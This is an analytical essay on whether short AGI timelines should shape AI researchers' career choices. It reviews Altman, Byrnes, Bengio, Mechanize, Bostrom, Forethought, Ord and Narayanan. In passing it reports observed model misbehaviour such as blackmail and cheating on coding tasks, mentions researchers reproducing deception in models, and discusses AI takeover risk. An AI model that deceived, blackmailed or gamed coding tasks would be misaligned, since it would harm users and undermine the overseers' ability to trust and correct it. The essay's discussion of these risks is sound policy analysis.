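Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different safety case for building AGI early. He wrote in a 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which the first AGI leads to much more powerful successors. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning without input from OpenAI's leaders.

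A slow takeoff gives researchers time to test safety methods on powerful systems and gives governments time to respond. It may be more likely if AGI comes early, because less unused computing power will have built up, which AI researchers call compute overhang. If developers spend ten years without the ideas needed for AGI while chips keep improving, whoever finds the ideas can immediately run them on far more computing power, and capabilities may jump. If developers instead use computing power as it becomes available, capabilities should grow in smaller steps. Coordination might also have been easier in 2023, when there were only a few frontier companies, all of them Western and most of them supportive of safety work.

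The argument therefore proposes to give up time before takeoff in exchange for time during it. If *l* is the number of months lost, *g* the number gained and *w* the value of a takeoff month relative to an earlier one, the exchange is worthwhile when

*w* × *g* > *l*

One commenter on the reconstruction guessed that giving up six months now would gain about three months later. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, hurrying loses six early months and gains the equivalent of 30. But if hurrying doesn't lengthen the takeoff, *g* is zero and the exchange is a loss.

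In the reconstruction, a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, so the case for starting early depends on an early start actually making takeoff slower. Another commenter objected that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, and that the choice companies really have is to accelerate. Altman's attempts to raise money for chip manufacturing also fit badly with a concern about too much computing power. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that carries on business as usual while planning to get everything right at some indefinite future time.

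Events since 2023 haven't helped the argument. US models are now rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's November essay, so coordination among Western companies would cover less of the field. He also wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Nobody knows whether a later start would have gone worse. But if takeoff has begun, Altman's premise is a reason to slow down, because speeding up capabilities now uses up the most valuable time.

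### Byrnes on the last stage of safety research

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "endgame safety" for work that people can do only shortly before or after they have dangerous AGI. He agrees that this work is necessary but sees no reason to bring that period forward, since it will come anyway and researchers can do the work then. He compares bringing it forward by five years to having every alignment researcher hibernate for five years and then carry on. He argues that they would do better to work through those years and do the endgame research as well.

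Byrnes also thinks people overrate how much late researchers will achieve. Those researchers will know more about AGI, but they'll be in a hurry because someone less careful may deploy it first. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make research go ten times faster, especially when the problem is conceptual, so a burst of late work can't always replace years of early work. A team that can reproduce deception in a model may not know how to stop it, or may discover that they have to start again with another design.

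A commenter doubted that many people seriously believed in rushing to the endgame just to start work on it. Byrnes also considers a more sensible version of the argument, that the endgame will go better if it comes sooner. The comparison with hibernation doesn't settle this version, because the timing changes the endgame itself. Another commenter gave an example in which a third of automated research would go to alignment if the endgame started immediately, but only an eighth if it started two years later, after less safety-minded companies had caught up. Byrnes considers such predictions fragile, since they require guessing which obstacles to AGI will be overcome first.

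None of this counts against doing safety research at a frontier company. Byrnes even says that if Google DeepMind discovered a dangerous insight and kept it secret, its safety team could use the insight while the company took more time over the endgame.

### Bengio's call to leave

In an open letter dated October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asks safety-minded employees to leave. He accepts that they have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he doubts that they are slowing the race enough. Safety work at a company sometimes conflicts with its main goal of making the next model easier to ship. An employee who fixes a model's bad behavior may remove the reason to delay its release.

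Bengio also distrusts the reasons people give themselves. For years he believed that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would solve it in time, because this let him keep doing work he loved. He sees similar fatalism in the colleagues described by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon said they had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

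Company leaders say that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does, and each says that only their own company will deploy it morally. Bengio rejects both claims because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He compares the situation to the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed because neither side would leave the race first. He also doesn't expect enough regulation in time.

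Finally, Bengio offers researchers an alternative employer, his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. This makes it easier for researchers whom LawZero would hire to leave the frontier companies. LawZero also gives Bengio an interest in persuading them to leave.

Some senior people who stayed at Anthropic agree with much of his diagnosis. Nolan reports that a month before the letter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These statements explain why companies keep building AI more than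 why a worried employee should stay.

Amodei gave the company's answer in November, arguing that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Alexander (2026), an outsider, gives the answer most relevant to an employee's choice. *Against SURA* argues against the idea that people and companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever happens to the race. Alexander thinks a global pause would give the best chance of survival. If that fails, Alexander wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence and use their lead over less careful competitors to do alignment research. Alexander argues that this backup plan needs careful companies to be in the lead and have strong alignment teams, and that mass resignations would sacrifice both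 for little or no increase in the chance of a pause.

The backup may not provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. If China refuses, he wants the companies to resume as slowly as they can without losing. Someone would still have to do the safety work at those companies, so even this more demanding plan doesn't clearly require safety researchers to quit.

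### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Bengio's appeal covers many jobs. Anthropic divides its technical research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Researchers in alignment capabilities develop ways to make models helpful, honest and harmless, which often makes the models more valuable to customers. Researchers in alignment science test whether those methods work. A researcher who finds hidden deception in a model can give the company a reason to wait, and can help other developers by publishing the method. The case for staying is strongest for such work, if managers act on bad results.

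Capabilities work taken up for safety reasons depends on more things going right. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer brings a careful company's AGI forward by ten days. Competitors copy or rediscover half the improvement, so the company's lead grows by five days. It uses two days for extra safety work before release and the other three to stay ahead. The world loses ten days before AGI and gains two days of safety research on a nearly finished system. In terms of time alone, the engineer's work does good only if each day gained is worth more than five of the days lost.

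Anthropic has tried to improve these odds. It said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, which makes its work harder to copy, and that it had used the first version of Claude for safety research before releasing it. The recent six-week delay shows that it will sometimes give up part of its lead. But if Amodei is right that current models are already so informative, the ten lost days are valuable too, and the late days are unlikely to be worth five times as much.

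The engineer could reply that the extra speed also makes a careful company more likely to win, which is a benefit if that company would build a much safer AGI than its competitors. But according to Hubinger, Anthropic doesn't yet know how to make a superintelligent AGI safe.

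## The view that short timelines are a reason to build AI faster

Some researchers want AGI sooner, whichever company builds it. They expect it to cure diseases and make almost everyone richer, so they believe each year of delay means deaths that AGI could have prevented. If they also think AGI is near, they see capabilities work as a chance to bring forward the best thing that will ever happen. Others take capabilities jobs because they fear China will build AGI first, or because they think it will arrive whatever they do.

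### Mechanize

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize, a startup that aimed to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that all three had been researchers at the forecasting nonprofit Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

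Mechanize's work is almost purely capabilities work. It sells leading AI companies simulated workplaces where a model has to fix a bug or add a feature to an application, and the model's grade serves as the reward in training.

Mechanize's founders favored speed even though their timelines weren't unusually short. In a New York Times interview quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, Besiroglu said he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". But according to HR Tech Feed's *Roundup*, Mechanize admitted that full automation would take decades, and Erdil's median is still 2040. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, disagreed with the founders but thought their decision followed from their beliefs, especially that AGI was relatively far off and its problems would be easy to solve. Long timelines can make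 it easier to favor speed because they seem to leave time to fix problems.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation may push wages below what a person needs to live. They argue that most people will still be far better off, because they'll also have income from investments, property and government payments. They consider a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. They also expect medicine to cure chronic diseases and perhaps reverse aging.

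The founders' model for this future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. In the comparison, AI has the role of the migrants and humanity has the role of the citizens. This assumes that people stay in control of the AI workforce, which safety researchers doubt. The founders concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

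The case for building AI faster also depends on AI being fairly safe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence trained by current methods would have alien goals and kill everyone. Barnett and his coauthors say that the bad behavior seen so far, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is rare and resembles human behavior. They reject the comparison between training and evolution because evolution could shape human motives only through genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They also doubt that developers will get only one chance to make AI safe. They expect AI to pass through many stages at which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, so developers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1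 and GPT-5.

The last argument is the strongest, but it is hard to reconcile with the goal of moving as fast as possible, because fixing problems between versions takes time. If AI systems soon do most of the research on their successors, the stages at which people could still correct a mistake may last only weeks.

### What a year of delay costs

Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 445* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the risks of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has now made the most careful case for not waiting long to build it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and waiting for a better surgeon only helps if the patient lives long enough.

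About 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a successful AGI would prevent most of these deaths, and that only people now alive count. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year, *P* the risk of extinction if developers launch AGI now, and *Q* the risk if they launch it a year later. A person's chance of reaching the long life that follows is 1 − *P* with an immediate launch and (1 − *d*)(1 − *Q*) with a year's delay. Delay is therefore better when

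*P* − *Q* > *d* × (1 − *Q*)

When the risk that the launch kills everyone is small, a year's delay has to cut that risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than are lost by waiting. If next year's launch would still be 20% likely to kill everyone, a cut of 0.6 points is enough, because a fifth of those who died waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

Much of the disagreement about how fast to build AI comes from different estimates of the initial risk. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, waiting that year lowers the risk by one percentage point and is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the same work lowers it by only 0.2 points, and people should go ahead. Someone who agrees with Mechanize's founders about the danger will therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who agrees with Hubinger, even if they have the same timelines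 and values.

Bostrom first compares launching AI immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, so launching would raise life expectancy even with a 97% risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on how many years AI adds, and would be 33% if it added only 20.

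The more realistic question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant rate *r* as safety research advances. The death rate is *m*₀ before AGI and *m*₁ after it. Setting the derivative of expected life-years to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the starting risk is low. But he sets the death rate, *m*₀, at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual rate is now less than a third of that, because most people are young. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after about eight months with a death rate of 2.5%, when the risk is still 19%. With a death rate of 0.75%, they should wait about 11 years, until the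 risk is 6%. The best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is much longer than eight months.

Bostrom's other adjustments can favor either a later or an earlier launch. Caring less about the distant future favors a later launch, unless life after AGI would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. Giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

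He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, so he recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause before full deployment, perhaps for months or a few years. In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but for some levels of risk the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

Short timelines add little to this argument. About as many people die each day before a 2029 AGI as before a 2040 one, so bringing AGI forward by a day saves roughly the same number of lives in either case. In Bostrom's model, acceleration can also gain more when AGI is far away, because there are more years to cut, while a pause is better near the end of development. If AGI comes soon, less safety work will have been done, so the starting risk is probably higher. A researcher whose forecast moves from 2040 to 2029 should, if anything, find this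 case for speed less convincing.

### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now, though he wrote in a LessWrong discussion of it that he would not argue that this approach is correct or that he endorses it overall. The assumption isn't eccentric, since voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

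Suppose future generations matter *F* times as much as everyone alive today. A year's delay still costs 0.75% of the people alive today, but extinction now costs 1 + *F* times as much as before, so the required cut in risk falls to 0.75/(1 + *F*) points. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe AGI might prevent. If those have a chance *b* of causing extinction during the year, the cut has to cover that as well:

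required cut = 0.75/(1 + *F*) + *b*

The last column below uses an illustrative *b* of 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000.

| Weight of future generations (*F*) | Required cut, no other dangers | Required cut, with other dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 points | 0.80 points |
| 9 | 0.075 points | 0.125 points |
| 99 | 0.0075 points | 0.058 points |
| 999 | 0.00075 points | 0.051 points |

Without other dangers, someone who gives future generations great weight should accept almost any delay that makes AGI safer. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view. Other dangers mean that each year of delay must reduce the risk from AGI by some minimum amount to be worthwhile, however many future people count. Binder (2021) modeled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational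 gamble for humanity. At 0.05 points a year, though, the minimum is a fifteenth of the original threshold, so the case for hurrying now depends mainly on other threats to human survival and hardly at all on cures.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is closer to death than most people and would gain more from an early success, but worries about being killed by AI before turning 65.

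### Rivalry with China

Some people would support a delay if the whole world observed it, but not if only American companies did. They fear that China's government would build AGI first and use it to dominate other countries. Short timelines make this argument stronger. The American lead is rarely more than a year, and it determines who builds AGI first only if AGI arrives before the lead disappears.

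The argument's strength depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with extinction. If someone thinks a Chinese victory would destroy a fifth of the future's value, then by their own standards, raising America's chance of winning by one percentage point justifies at most about 0.2 percentage points of added extinction risk. Researchers in China can reason the same way, and if both sides act on the argument, each has a stronger incentive to cut back on safety, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

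Bostrom agrees that neither side could easily pause alone if the two countries were equally advanced. He suggests they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development to less cooperative countries or into the military.

It is hard to tell how many researchers take capabilities jobs because of China. Bengio's letter attributes the argument to company leaders, who also have commercial reasons to make it.

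### The belief that AGI will come anyway

Mechanize's founders made this argument in the essay *The future of AI is already written*. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes it at length and disputes it. The founders argue that inventions follow quickly once the conditions for them exist. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies, despite having been separated for more than 10,000 years. They think AI that can do whole jobs is more like nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them, than like nuclear power, which countries can restrict because coal and gas serve the same purpose.

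Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, replies that the way a technology develops is not inevitable. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and subsidies and deliberate research made renewable energy competitive long before the market would have. Drago also argues that the choices of individual researchers matter because very few people can advance the most capable AI, and finds it odd that a company should work so hard to recruit people for something supposedly inevitable.

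Even if AGI is inevitable, its date might not be. In their essay, the founders present the real choice as whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it, but they can hasten it only if the date can move. If it can, researchers are partly responsible for the timing and still have to ask whether reaching AGI a year sooner would do more good than another year of safety work. The founders base their answer on the benefits of automation and their low estimate of the risk. If AGI is inevitable, that means only that refusing to help won't prevent it altogether.

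### Money and the fear of being left behind

Speeding up AI pays well. Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026, a year after its launch, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that by August, Google was proposing to pay $1.5 billion for the company's technology and talent. Google had completed the deal by September 12, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). This doesn't prove that the founders were motivated by money. They published detailed reasons for wanting automation, and Mowshowitz thought those reasons were more than enough to explain their decision.

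Short timelines could make high salaries more tempting. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages may collapse after AGI and that people might then live on dividends, welfare or charity. A researcher who expects this by 2030 has only a few years to build savings from a high salary. Some programmers talk this way. In an online discussion of a January 2026 blog post, *You have three minutes to escape the perpetual underclass*, one commenter was betting on staying "on the right side of the scissors for a while longer". A few online comments are weak evidence of how many AI researchers choose jobs out of this fear.

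The fear is also mainly a reason to join a frontier company in any role, rather than to do capabilities work in particular, because safety staff such as Carlsmith get shares too. If Barnett and colleagues are right that even small amounts of capital will be enough for a comfortable life, someone on an ordinary engineer's salary has little need to hurry.

Wanting to live longer is an even weaker selfish reason for most researchers to hurry. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. A one-year delay therefore improves that person's own odds of survival if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of the threshold for the population as a whole. Young researchers who want to hurry so that people can live longer must be thinking mostly of older people, such as their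 parents.

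## The view that timelines should not decide the choice

A researcher can think AGI by 2029 is quite likely and still doubt that the forecast should determine their next job. A forecast gives the probability of each date, but not how much good that person could do if AGI came then, which depends on the problem they work on and what they can contribute. People who take this view still use timelines, but expect other considerations to decide most cases.

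### Leverage at three dates

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies will very likely reach that point first, and most governments and industries will have had little time to adapt. By 2035 China might be ahead, and by 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

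A strategy's *leverage* at a given date is how much good a person should expect it to do if automation happens then. Anyone choosing between strategies has to weight the leverage at each date by the probability of that date. Forethought estimates only the leverage.

Let *s* be the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and *v* the value of the future if it does, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value of the future is *s* × *v*, so there are two ways to raise it:

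takeover impact = Δ*s* × *v*

trajectory impact = *s* × Δ*v*

Most technical safety research aims to raise *s*. Work to stop a small group from seizing power with AI's help raises *v*. People who argue for concentrating on short timelines usually compare how much they can raise *s* at each date and leave out *v*. If the future is worth more on medium timelines, the same cut in takeover risk does more good there.

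Mia and Will separately estimated *v* for Forethought by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and good outcomes in the rows above it. Mia's figure comes first in each cell.

| Probability | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
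| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product (*v*) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

By these estimates, the future is worth about 30% (Mia) to 50% (Will) more on medium timelines than on short ones. It is also worth more on medium timelines than on long ones, though Forethought overstates this difference for Mia. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the printed 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

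Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035. At Will's ratio, that is worth as much as a cut of about 1.5 points in 2027, so this person has more leverage on short timelines only if they could cut the risk by more than that in 2027. At Mia's ratio, the threshold is 1.3 points. If they think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the threshold at Will's ratio doubles to 3 points.

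Some people can pass this test easily. If the number of safety workers grows from 2,000 by 20% a year, as in the earlier illustration of diminishing returns, a person-year counts about 21 times as much if the deadline is the end of 2027 as it does if the deadline is the end of 2035. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the test, and it advises them to focus on the shorter timelines. So a machine-learning researcher who could begin safety work next month gets much the same advice from Forethought as from people who want everyone to move into safety now.

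Donors get different advice. On short timelines, the field will probably run short of people before money, because there isn't time to start the projects and train the staff needed to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. Donors should therefore plan for dates closer to 2035. A later date probably also means a slower takeoff, which would give donors longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that people still control. For work that raises *v*, Forethought tentatively suggests planning for dates around 2045, because a takeover is less likely by default on long timelines, so the improvement is more likely to matter.

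Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its estimates are uncertain. The row on concentrated power would by itself make 2035 only 5 to 8% better than 2027. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from the two rows about values. Mia describes the numbers there as "illegible guesses", and Mia and Will differ by more than a factor of three on whether people with good values will hold power. Forethought accepts that estimates made on another day could have ranked short timelines highest. The fall after 2035 also depends heavily on the assumption that a future led by China would be worse, so a researcher who doubts that has less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. Even if the numbers are wrong, the model's structure still shows that comparing dates by how much risk someone can remove is only half the calculation.

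### Planning with a wide range of dates

Ord argues in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and nobody is in a good position to rule out everyone else's view. Individual forecasters also give wide ranges.

Kokotajlo, whom people treat as the leading voice for short timelines, spreads his forecast over decades. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching that level by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later, so a person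 who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

These forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Within about three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A career plan that depends on such a date could need revising within months.

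The group's later forecast comes partly from a model of *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *U* now, has to reach *A* for an Automated Coder, and doubles in this sense every *T* months, the wait in months is

*T* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's middle estimates as *U* = 2, *A* = 20 and *T* = 5, which imply a wait of 21 months. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downward. The wait is 33 months if *U* is 1.2 and 44 months if it is 1.04. This disputed measurement alone can therefore move the date by nearly two years, and errors in the model could add to the uncertainty.

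The full model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One of the three forecasters thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All of these figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they aren't quite forecasts of what will happen. Waiting for a narrower range may not help. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but thinks the uncertainty could grow if progress looks slower, because the probability would spread over more distant years.

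A wide range of possible dates includes near ones, which may deserve most of a researcher's attention, so a researcher need not plan for the middle of the range. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and has doubled the pace of science. On that forecast, work aimed at the next five years is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good, if AI arrives in that period, as work aimed at later dates would do if AI arrives later. For a researcher who gives even odds, as Kokotajlo roughly did for his own milestone, the near-term work only has to do more good than the later work.

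So researchers who hold the two forecasts should choose different work only if the true ratio is between one and four. If it is 20, both should prepare for early AGI, and if it is below one, neither should. This is probably the best argument that timelines matter less than people think, and it applies to anyone whose forecast falls between Ord's and Kokotajlo's. It doesn't apply to someone who gives early AGI a 1% chance, who would need a ratio of 99 to justify preparing for it.

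Ord accepts the case for hedging against early AGI and wants governments and academics to do much more of it. But Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on early dates instead of hedging. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests that different people in this group prepare for different dates. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give it up. Ord guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

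This view draws on Ord's own experience of hesitating to write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because AGI might come too soon. Ord has since met many people who work on those threats because they read it. Ord later thought there was no time for another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. One successful book is weak evidence about slow projects in general. Dividing work among possible AGI arrival dates also requires knowing how many people are already working on each, which Ord admits is hard to find out.

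### Personal fit

If the same work suits a wide range of forecasts, differences between people may matter more. *Personal fit*, an entry in a reference guide for the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), defines personal fit as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. When people can coordinate, comparative advantage also matters, so someone might do best to leave a job they're good at to a colleague who is good at nothing else.

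The value of a researcher's work depends on fit multiplied by leverage. Suppose a researcher would be four times as productive as the usual hire in work that produces results in the 2030s, but only average in a safety job that produces results by 2029, and that the usual hire does equally valuable work in both. The safety job is then the better choice only if work for the early date has more than four times the leverage, after weighting by probability. If a year of applications has only a one in three chance of leading to that job, and otherwise achieves nothing, the threshold rises to 12 times. A new forecast that raises the leverage ratio from two to three should not change this researcher's choice.

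Current advice from 80,000 Hours gives fit a large role. The organisation doesn't tell everyone to plan for the shortest timeline, mainly because of Todd's comparison of senior officials with new graduates. Vacancies matter too. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers effective what staff they lacked, many named operations, which includes management, hiring and accounting. Its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* lists chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers among the hard-to-fill posts. A machine-learning researcher who is also a good manager might therefore do more for safety by running a team than by doing experiments. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) describes METR as having about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter.

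Motivation is harder to plan around because it changes. Todd describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in remaining a philosopher. She tried evidence-based policy, moved into AI ethics, and eventually led AI policy at a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the work very interesting. A capabilities researcher who expects safety work to be dull might feel differently after doing it for six months, although a careers book is less likely to include people who tried it and remained bored.

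Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to work on AI, but Todd carried on building the effective altruism movement because it suited his skills better and the future of AI was very uncertain. He moved to AI as timelines shortened. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice earlier, since many of the people who followed it have senior posts in safety teams, nonprofits and governments.

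Nobody has measured whether fit varies more than leverage. Todd's comparison rests on a guess, and it describes a difference in seniority, which takes years to acquire, more than a difference in talent. The argument is also weakest for machine-learning researchers, the people this choice concerns most. Their skills carry over to safety work, so their fit for the two kinds of job may be similar, and the choice would then depend on leverage. Fit is a much stronger reason for a chip designer, or a mathematician with no interest in experiments, to stay in their current field.

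### Researchers who doubt that AGI is the right thing to plan for

Some researchers reject the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to have enormous effects but object to thinking of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence.

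Their argument about dates depends on separating three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, illustrates with legal work. A company trains a better language model (invention), someone builds a legal research tool with it (innovation), and law firms gradually adopt the tool and change how they work (diffusion). Progress in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan told the International Conference on Machine Learning in July that no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, the date of AGI is a poor basis for a career choice, whether it comes in 2028 or 2045.

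The vagueness of "AGI" supports the same conclusion, since people can't plan for a date if they won't agree that it has passed. Ord has a good answer, which is that hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud can't say exactly where the cloud begins, but can still rope themselves together before they enter it. He concedes that the term becomes less useful as AI gets closer to the boundary, and thinks it is already "getting a bit misty".

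Narayanan thinks the disagreement has practical consequences. In the July talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says that people who expect AI to replace their skills within a few years may be right to build wealth quickly, as many in Silicon Valley have done. He expects AI to amplify human work instead, which makes this an excellent time to develop judgment and skills that complement it. In his view, anyone who chooses money and turns out to be wrong will have wasted perhaps the best years in history for learning. His advice therefore depends on a belief about what kind of technology AI will be, rather than on a particular date.

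Narayanan's own research follows from this view. He leads a team at Princeton that studies how to evaluate AI agents, including the qualities besides capability that determine whether people can use them. He and Kapoor had previously written mostly about present-day effects of AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would shift their focus toward the medium-term future, because their original essay on AI as normal technology had become the most influential thing either had done. They changed their work a good deal without adopting short timelines.

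Results from 2026 have weakened one part of the case for scepticism about AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. After that, a researcher can't reasonably dismiss AGI on the ground that AI only imitates easy work. Narrower doubts remain. Ord argued in the summer that AI had yet to show it could choose which questions were worth asking or invent new branches of mathematics. The proof doesn't show that AI can choose such questions, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis long before.

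The claim about diffusion has held up better. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), which presents a November talk to historians, described people taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job from 2022 end to end without supervision. Radiologists, whom people have long expected AI to replace, are in greater demand than before. Todd thinks this is because they spend only about a third of their time looking at images.

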